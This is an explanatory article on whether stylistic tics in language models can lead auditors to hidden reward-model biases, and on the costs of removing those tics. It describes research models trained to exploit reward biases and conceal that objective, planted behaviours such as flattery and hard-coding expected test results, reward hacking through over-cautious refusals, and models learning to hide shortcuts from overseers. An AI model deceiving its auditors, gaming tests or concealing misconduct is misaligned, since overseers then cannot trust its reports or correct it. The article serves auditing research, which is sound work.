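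The way Dolci was built suggests a possible common cause. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer, so training on them teaches any consistent difference between the two, whether in their use of tables or in their refusals. Researchers could train one copy of the SFT model on these pairs and another on the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. If formatting rose and refusals fell only in the first copy, pairing a large model with a small one probably caused both changes. Even then, the changes might come from separate differences between the Qwen models, in which case correcting one would leave the other in place.

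Arena's data raise the same question. Its voters liked headings and disliked refusals, but Movva and colleagues didn't report whether reversing the 1,000 votes about refusals changed the reward model's preference for headings. They did test whether the voters' tendency to reject answers that avoided sexual content was just another effect of their dislike of refusals. When they removed every pair in which either model had explicitly refused, 8.8 percent of the data, the preference for sexual content was as strong as before.

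## Can a tic lead an auditor to a hidden bias?

An auditor can use a tic to decide where to start looking, but it is unreliable evidence of what the reward favours. A formula that estimates the reward from the habit gets even the direction of the preference wrong for "nuanced", a word that can be checked against raters' choices. Auditors have found some hidden biases that researchers planted, though the habits that show up in ordinary conversation were the easiest to find.

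### Running the formula backwards

Under a KL penalty, training multiplies the odds of a feature by exp(δ/β), where δ is the feature's reward advantage. Anyone who has measured the odds before and after training can therefore solve for δ:

$$\hat\delta = \beta \,\ln\frac{\text{odds after training}}{\text{odds before training}}$$

The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the estimate δ̂ into a predicted preference, σ(δ̂), the share of raters who would choose the answer with the feature over an equally good one without it.

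A test can use the counts from Juzek and Ward's comparison of Llama 3.2 3B Base with its post-trained version, Instruct. For words this rare, the ratio of the two rates nearly equals the ratio of the odds. The last column assumes that β was 0.1, a common setting for DPO.

| Word | Uses per million, Base | Uses per million, Instruct | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 61% |
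| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 60% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 58% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 58% |

Juzek and Ward's participants chose the high-scoring version of an abstract only 46.6 percent of the time in pairs where that version contained "nuanced". Given that preference, the formula predicts that training would make the word about a quarter as common, but it became about 84 times as common.

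Changing β can't fix this. The word "nuanced" became more common, so any positive β implies a preference for it above 50 percent. Even at β = 0.02, the implied preference only falls to 52 percent. Assuming that Meta trained in several rounds doesn't fix it either, since five rounds with the same reward would also only lower the estimate to 52 percent.

Chance explains little of the gap. Base's rate of 0.6 per million comes from about one occurrence in 2.3 million words, so the true ratio could be from about 15 to more than 3,000. But the formula uses the logarithm of the ratio, so that whole range implies a preference of between 57 and 69 percent. The raters' figure is uncertain too, because it rests on only about eight pairs. Allowing for differences between the pairs, the raters' true preference could be from roughly 40 to 53 percent, so they may not have disliked the word at all, but they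 are unlikely to have liked it as much as the formula implies.

### What breaks the inference

The most obvious problem is that the formula describes one round of training against a reward, starting from the SFT model, while Juzek and Ward's counts measure the change from the base model. If SFT made "nuanced" 40 times as common and preference training then doubled its frequency, the implied preference would be 52 percent. For the raters' 46.6 percent to fit, SFT would have had to make the word about 330 times as common, and preference training would then have had to remove three-quarters of the increase.

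Another problem is that an auditor who ranked words by implied preference would put "radar" level with "underscore", though its figure of 58 percent almost certainly doesn't reflect how many raters like the word. Several of the abstracts in the sample were about radar, and Juzek and Ward explain that Instruct used the word in its continuations while Base didn't.

Even if the counts came from the right two models, δ̂ would include the effect of everything that accompanies the word. Adding up the exponential formula over all answers with a feature F, and over all answers without it, gives

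$$\hat\delta = \beta\,\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid F\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{not } F\right]}$$

where the averages are over the starting model's answers. If the feature adds the same amount to every answer's reward and the answers are otherwise alike, this equals δ. If not, a few excellent answers can dominate it. Suppose that every answer without "nuanced" gets a reward of 0, and so do 99 of every 100 answers with it, while the hundredth is a superb analysis with a reward of 1. The average advantage is only 0.01. At β = 0.1, however, the superb answer's exponential is about 22,000, and δ̂ comes out at 0.54, which corresponds to a preference of 63 percent. Bhalla and colleagues' formula, with its separate term for each concept, likewise holds only if the concepts are statistically independent.

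Word rates are also a poor substitute for the share of answers with a feature once the feature is common. If bold type goes from 50 to 95 percent of answers, its share nearly doubles, but its odds rise 19-fold. At β = 0.1, the change in share gives an implied preference of 52 percent, while the change in odds gives 57 percent. Using a word five times in one answer instead of once also raises its rate without changing the share of answers that contain it.

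Juzek and Ward's participants may also have been poor stand-ins for Meta's raters, who may have had different tastes, judged other kinds of text, or made their choices before readers associated "nuanced" with AI. Finally, if training did not reach the best policy, δ̂ will be too small or too large.

An auditor with access to both models' probabilities can avoid some of these problems by using them instead of counts. When two versions of an answer differ by only one word, DPO's implicit reward gives one version's advantage over the other as β times the difference between their log-probability ratios. Christian and colleagues similarly treated the differences in log-probability between the Llama and Gemma base models as an implicit reward, and found the same biases in it as in the reward models built on them.

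Their result also calls for caution, because the calculation produced a reward even though neither base model was made by training the other against one. Any two language models assign different probabilities to text, so an auditor can always compute an implicit reward, even for a feature that no rater or reward model favoured.

### Many rewards fit the same choices

Having the preference data would not settle the question either. Lamparth and colleagues review two reasons why comparisons can't identify a unique reward. One is harmless, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

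Suppose that in every pair the chosen answer has one more heading and one more technical term than the rejected one. A reward of 1 per heading, 1 per technical term, or half a point for each would fit these choices equally well, and more pairs of the same kind would not tell the three rewards apart. But they would train different assistants, because a new answer can have one feature without the other.

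*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses this ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over possible rewards and checking how uncertain the result is. Most methods for inferring a reward from behaviour return a single estimate, which can look far more certain than it is. The paper then trains a model on the inferred reward to test whether that reward is good enough to be useful. An auditor who finds that "likes headings" and "likes jargon" are about equally probable at least knows which matched edit to test next.

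### A model trained to exploit 52 biases

Researchers can test auditors properly only when somebody knows the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit a long list of reward-model biases and conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and published it. The list contains 52 invented biases of reward models, many of which would pass for ordinary tics. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to chocolate in recipes, numbers with needless decimal places, film recommendations, and a country's population in brackets after its name. One dangerous bias is that they supposedly give lower scores to health answers that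 encourage the user to see a doctor.

The training had three stages. The model first learned about the biases from invented documents, which attributed them to a study at Oxford. It then went through DPO, for which the researchers sampled six answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how many of the applicable biases it exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. A final round of DPO taught the model to hide the objective when questioned.

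The researchers kept five biases out of the DPO data, but DPO still made the model exploit them more often, along with the biases it had been trained to exploit. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the high-scoring answers made the model exploit the five less often than before. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filtering left in examples where the answer could have exploited one of the five but didn't. SFT would train the model to imitate those answers, while DPO trains it on the contrast between good and bad answers.

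This is the best reason to think that one odd habit can point to others. If training has taught a model to do whatever reward models score highly, an unnecessary decimal place and a missing referral to a doctor can have the same cause. But the model's training had included descriptions of all 52 biases, including the five, so it was applying a list it had already learned. The researchers also tested a new bias, which they described in a news article in the prompt. The Llama model exploited it only slightly more when the article attributed the preference to a reward model than to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The effect was clearer in the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, where the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

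Once the last stage of training was complete, asking the model about a tic no longer revealed the bias behind it. In one conversation, the model gave the efficiency of photosynthesis as 3.5 percent, "or roughly 1:28 odds", and the user asked whether some internal rule made it write probabilities in two formats. Before the last stage, the model attributed this habit to a bias in the reward models. Afterwards, the tic was just as visible, but the model called the odds "a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

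Indirect questions did no better. The original model had revealed the biases in 1.2 percent of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4 percent when it completed a third-person description of an assistant. On the rebuilt model, both rates were close to zero.

The internal evidence was more promising. Among the sparse-autoencoder features that were most active as the model began its answers, the researchers found one that also responded when the model added a population figure, used needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The same feature responded to the invented documents. An auditor who started from the decimals could have used it to find other habits that had nothing to do with numbers. But in the original Llama model the feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, so its meaning isn't obvious, and nobody tested whether a team could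 have used it to find the answer.

### Auditors that are models

A human team can't repeat an auditing game, because it already knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave the job to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The largest test of this kind so far is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which has 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours and was trained not to admit it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

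The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could use only ordinary conversation. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, which appear in everyday answers. It did much worse on behaviours that need a specific trigger. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. It then used a tool that had the model write many possible user messages, and the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 29 of 32 runs across two versions of the model.

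The most useful tools had a second model prepare many varied prompts. The best of them raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

Some of the failures show how a visible habit can mislead. In two of them, the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One model became drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though it had summaries describing the rising enthusiasm. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

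The ten guesses make the test easier than a real audit, where a developer has to decide which suspicion to pursue. The behaviours in *AuditBench* also come from brief, targeted training, so they may leave clearer traces than a bias that developed gradually.

Other automated searches, such as the one that found a preference for redundant spaces, examine the reward model itself. *RewardExplainer* (2026) took 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, generated possible explanations for each score, and filtered them with counterfactual tests. Six candidate biases remained, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and quantified uncertainty. Further training on examples aimed at such biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general ability. This kind of search can start without a tic, but it requires access to the reward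 model, which outsiders seldom have for commercial assistants.

### When training on style changes conduct

So far, the tic and the serious fault have both been effects of one reward. But learning an unusual style might itself change how a model behaves. An auditor would then find no second bias in the reward, because the style would have caused the harm.

The idea comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly elsewhere. In the first example, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it then suggested violence as a way to make quick money. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) reports that models with this problem also tended to state unpopular tastes in art and music. Woodruff tried the reverse, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes. On the questions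 from the original research, an average of 15.9 percent of its answers were misaligned.

As a control, Woodruff used a similar dataset of popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, and it produced notably less misalignment. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the answers stated them mildly and explained them at length, and the results also held for Qwen2.5 32B. The unpopularity of the tastes therefore seems to matter more than the habit of expressing taste. One reader of Woodruff's post objected that the model may simply have learned to say unpopular things, some of which happen to be harmful. Testing the model on views that are unpopular but ethical would help separate the two explanations.

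Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and found a smaller effect, with 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) misaligned. When they repeated an experiment from *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025), which used correct, harmless training answers that mentioned excrement, the rate was 4.5 percent. They cite a rate of 4.0 percent for training on deliberately misaligned code.

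The replication used only these two datasets, so it had no popular tastes for comparison. Nearly a quarter of the answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes were too incoherent to count, which suggests the training damaged the model more generally. Gupta and colleagues say their results can't distinguish a change of persona from a loss of ability or a general weakening of safety training. They also had different AI judges score the same answers under slightly different rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

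Profanity comes closer to a pure change of style. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, the pseudonymous researcher megasilverfist had a model write about topics from Wikipedia, then had another model add swearing while keeping the facts. The researcher filtered out rewrites that changed anything else, which left about 2,000, and trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these and another on the original, polite answers.

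An AI judge rated many of the foul-mouthed model's answers as badly misaligned. The researcher read the 75 with the worst ratings and found that only ten were clearly malicious and two more were selfish. Most were crude but otherwise harmless. One answer to a bored user got the lowest possible score, although it was mainly an offer of help with insults added. The judge still penalised swearing after the researcher told it to ignore tone. The copy trained on polite answers produced no malicious answers, so training the model to swear probably did change some of its behaviour, but most of the apparent effect came from the judge's bias about style.

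*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measures such changes more carefully. Its benchmark uses 3,202 test items to score eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. It excludes items on the training data's subject, and it tracks ability and coherence so that confusion isn't counted as malice. For 12 of the 13 training datasets, a control model was trained on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls hardly changed. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had become worse.

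None of these experiments trained a model on an ordinary tic. A polite assistant avoids both swearing and a love of unpopular music, and every training example contained the unusual style. It is an open question whether rewarding the word "nuanced" or bulleted lists could change a model's conduct in the same way.

### An audit in six steps

Suppose an assistant has started to put odds after its percentages, as in "3.5 percent (1:28)", and its developer wants to know whether the assistant learned anything worse along with the habit.

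1. Count the habit. The developer has the assistant answer several thousand varied prompts, and people judge how often the odds were useful. Small differences need large samples. Telling a rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent takes about 2,300 answers from each model.

2. Compare training stages, using the same prompts for each. If the odds appeared during SFT, the example answers are the first suspect. If they appeared during preference training, the reward is, and the backwards formula gives a rough idea of how large an advantage to look for.

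3. Score matched edits. The reward model rates the same answers with and without the odds, after a rewriting model has processed both versions. If the odds alone raise the score, the reward favours them. If they don't, the reward may favour something that usually accompanies them, such as numerical detail, and the developer can edit that next.

4. Search the training data for pairs in which only one answer has the odds, and look at what else distinguishes the chosen answers. This step is the likeliest to lead from a tic to something hidden. The pairs might all come from one source whose preferred answers also leave out advice to see a doctor.

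5. Retrain without the suspect pairs or the suspect part of the reward. A comparison model should lose the same number of randomly chosen pairs, since a smaller dataset can change behaviour by itself, and each version needs several runs. OpenAI reported no run of this kind in its goblin investigation.

6. Test substantive behaviour separately, with tests chosen before the retraining. For this assistant they would include medical questions that call for a doctor, false claims by users, and questions it is likely to get wrong. People should read a sample of the answers, because an AI judge may mark an answer down for its style.

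If the assistant stops giving odds and its medical advice improves, while the comparison model stays the same, the material the developer removed caused both the odds and the poor advice. If the assistant stops giving odds but still fails to send people to a doctor, that failure comes from somewhere else in its training, and the developer no longer has a visible habit to help trace it.

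## What happens to a model when a tic is removed?

A developer can remove most of a tic with little measurable damage if the method acts only on the unwanted words. Changing the reward is riskier. In one experiment, a penalty for long answers shortened them but also made the model less accurate. The tests that developers usually run on a repaired reward can't reliably detect that kind of damage.

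### Telling the model to stop

The simplest fix is to tell the model what to avoid, but *Antislop* warns that giving it a list of banned words has limited effect and can backfire. ChatGPT used to write em dashes even when users' custom instructions forbade them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On November 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that such instructions now worked and called this a "small-but-happy win", according to ARY News' *OpenAI finally lets users ban em dashes in ChatGPT custom instructions*. The announcement covered only users who gave ChatGPT that instruction.

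Freeburg tested explicit bans on em dashes a few months later. GPT-5.4 used none, while the older GPT-4.1 still used 6.97 per thousand words in longer essays. GPT-5.4 also used far fewer than GPT-4.1 when the prompt didn't mention them, so OpenAI seems to have lowered the default rate as well. How it did so is unclear. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for November 2025 to August 2026 describe fewer caveats, fewer bullet-heavy answers and fewer teasers such as "If you want…", but they don't mention em dashes.

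According to Freeburg, Altman had earlier acknowledged that OpenAI increased ChatGPT's use of em dashes because users liked them. If so, the company later had to help users get rid of a habit they had once liked.

Instructing a model to avoid a tic doesn't change the model itself. OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, for example, but the model still tended to mention them when people ran it without that instruction.

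### Blocking the words

A developer can also block words while the model is writing. The crude way is to forbid the first token of each unwanted word. But if a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", forbidding "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token. With 8,000 banned patterns, this method reduced the writing score of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 68 to 28 out of 100.

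The filter in *Antislop* waits until a whole banned pattern has appeared. It then goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The parameter s sets the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. At s = 0.2, the ban cuts 0.99 to 0.0099. The filter discards any candidate less than a tenth as likely as the best one, and "Mural" is still only a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry", so the model still writes "Tapestry". In a story where several other words would fit, the same ban usually removes the word. At s = 0.4, the filter removed about 90 percent of banned patterns from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

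At full strength, the backtracking method removed every banned pattern, and the writing score rose slightly. It can also catch sentence templates, and it eliminated "not X but Y" from a small Qwen model's answers. However, backtracking slowed generation by 69 percent with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000. The researchers consider these worst cases, since few users would need such long lists.

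### Training the words out

To avoid the delay, the researchers trained the ban into the model. Each training example stops just before a banned pattern. One stops after "Once upon a time, Princess" and marks "Elara" as rejected and several plausible names, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", as chosen. Gemma wrote "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. The method, *final token preference optimization* (FTPO), stops raising an alternative's score once it leads the banned token's by a set margin. It also penalises changes to the scores of all the other tokens.

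The table compares FTPO with DPO trained on the same preference pairs. The last three columns are scores, and the original model's vocabulary diversity is set at 100.

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
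| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed more patterns than DPO and did much less harm. DPO has no built-in stopping point, so it keeps widening the gap between chosen and rejected words after the model has learned the preference. FTPO still had small drawbacks. The version trained on 2,000 patterns lost about three percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B was so sensitive that the researchers trained only its last layer, which removed 66 percent of the patterns.

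Both writing scores came from AI judges, which may share the preferences that produced the tics. *Antislop* calls for human raters to repeat the test. The removal rate counts only patterns on the list, so it would be just as high if the model began overusing "Nadia" instead of "Elara". Training on several alternatives at once should make that less likely. But replacement does happen in commercial models. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly stopped using em dashes, yet it had almost as many tells in total as its predecessor.

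### A penalty for long answers

A developer who dislikes padding may prefer to change the reward, so that the model learns to be brief in general. Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting, differing only in random seed. At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points of reward. The table gives averages over the four seeds.

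| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Answers got shorter, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But on open questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by four points. Confidence also became less informative. The model had stated more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 72 percent of the time without the penalty, but only 65 percent of the time with the strongest penalty. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause them. There was no clear change in how often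 the model abandoned its answers when a user objected.

The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that training exploits another bias after one is corrected. In their explanation, hedges are penalized for the length they add. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so at λ = 8 it lowers the reward by 0.7 points. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, and the penalty adds to the pressure to drop the hedge.

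That would explain the rise in confidence better than it explains the loss of accuracy, which accounts for most of the widening gap between the two. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models earned more reward by sounding confident, and some other effect of the penalty may have made the answers worse. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29 to 52 percent. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy could be due to chance. The experiment covers only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It is good evidence that a length penalty can make a model worse in other ways, but weaker evidence about how that happens.

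The damage may also take a different form in another model. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, a policy trained with a similar penalty but a different reward model still exploited its reward, this time through over-cautious refusals.

### Why a fixed test can miss the damage

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. They might confirm that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can always distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

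Their proof uses an invented example with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The original reward counts all three equally, and the repair drops length. The researchers then imagine four starting models, which differ only in how the features go together in the answers they write. If each feature varies by the same amount, the repair changes the average of any feature j in the trained model's answers by

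$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\rho_j}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between that feature and length in the starting model's answers. When training stops rewarding length, it also stops promoting whatever usually comes with length. The table shows the four cases, with one sign reversed from the original proof to match the experiment above.

| Longer answers from the starting model tend to be | Confidence after the repair | Quality after the repair | Result |
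|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Unchanged | Rises | Bias removed |
| Worse and less confident | Rises | Rises | Improvement, but with a new bias |
| Slightly better and less confident | Rises | Falls | Bias moved |
| Better | Unchanged | Falls | Overcorrection |

The test set and both versions of the reward are the same in all four cases, so the test scores are too. The outcome depends on correlations in the starting model's answers, which the test set doesn't contain. Adding more questions of the same kind, or a separate section on sycophancy, wouldn't help.

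The formula may also explain why blocking one formatting habit tended to reduce the others. If answers with more bold type also have more tables, a model that stops learning to use one will learn to use the other less. Hedging makes answers longer, so a penalty on length pushes the model toward more confident answers.

The proof shows that fixed tests can fail, but they can still be useful. The researchers cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the quality of the models trained with those reward models, as judged by other reward models.

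The remedy is to train one model with the original reward and one with the repaired reward, then compare their answers. The developer has to measure quality and every other feature that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting model from a different family. If full training is too expensive, the developer can use each reward model to pick the best of many answers. If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction to see whether it was just too strong. This procedure can't rule out changes in features that nobody measured.

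### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence that it removed the bias without another taking its place. Five lowered quality in at least one test, including two that the researchers retested. Twelve improved quality in the trained or selected answers, but their studies measured too few other features. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure the repair's own effect on quality in such answers. No study measured confidence, although a length penalty is likely to affect it. Some of the 12 may well have succeeded completely, since the review found only that their evidence was insufficient.

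One of the five changed the training data so that preferred answers were not longer, on average, than rejected ones. This cut a reward model's accuracy on the WebGPT question set from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above guessing. In a later test by other researchers, a model trained this way won 25 percent of comparisons and lost 45 percent. Length had evidently carried some information about quality, and balancing the data removed that along with the bias. Recent reward models that give lower scores to correct but padded solutions may have the same problem.

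The researchers retested two methods of correcting an existing reward model for length. They had each corrected model choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. The first method estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts that trend. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But the model has to choose between answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the link between length and reward became stronger for three of the four newer reward models on general questions, and for all four on school mathematics. After the correction, the accuracy of the mathematical answers chosen by AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

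The second method removes the direction for length from the reward model's activations. On general questions, this weakened the link between length and reward within prompts for all five reward models. The answers chosen by four of them improved, but those chosen by AllenAI-Llama-8B won only 46.2 percent of comparisons with its original choices. Removing the direction for assistant style from the assistant's own activations made its answers less fluent and less relevant.

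### Are tics worth removing?

The best reason to remove tics is that they annoy readers and reduce variety. Nearly nine in ten stories from four models draw on the same 11 words, so a writer who asks the models for ideas gets fewer of them. Tics also cause trouble for people who write that way themselves. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, describes the em dash as increasingly making readers ask whether a person wrote a text alone.

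A ban can also remove useful language. Some corrections need "not X but Y", and *Antislop* warns that its method could suppress legitimate dialects. That danger is real because "delve" is an ordinary word in formal Nigerian English. The paper recommends soft bans and having a person check the list of banned phrases. Users also disagree about what they want. After some of them found GPT-5 cold, OpenAI made it use phrases like "good question" more often, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. The company said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. When tastes vary this much, letting each user control the setting makes more sense than retraining the model for everyone.

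Removing a tic also removes a warning sign. Readers lose little, because em dashes were never reliable evidence of AI writing and the telltale signs change with each release. The loss matters more to developers. OpenAI found the faulty Nerdy reward because people had noticed goblins in the model's writing, and filtering out the word could have hidden the problem without fixing it.

The loss would be more serious if training removed signs of misconduct. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in the reasoning it writes before answering, the model could learn to stop mentioning them but keep taking them. Fewer mentions therefore wouldn't show that it took fewer shortcuts. A developer can learn far more from a mention of a shortcut than from an em dash, but it would be a mistake to train away any visible sign and treat its absence as proof that the underlying problem was fixed.

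Filters and instructions keep users from seeing a tic but leave it in the model, so the developer can still study it by switching off the filter or instruction. Retraining removes the tic and the evidence it provides. A developer who wants to retrain should first find out what caused the tic and keep a copy of the old model for comparison.
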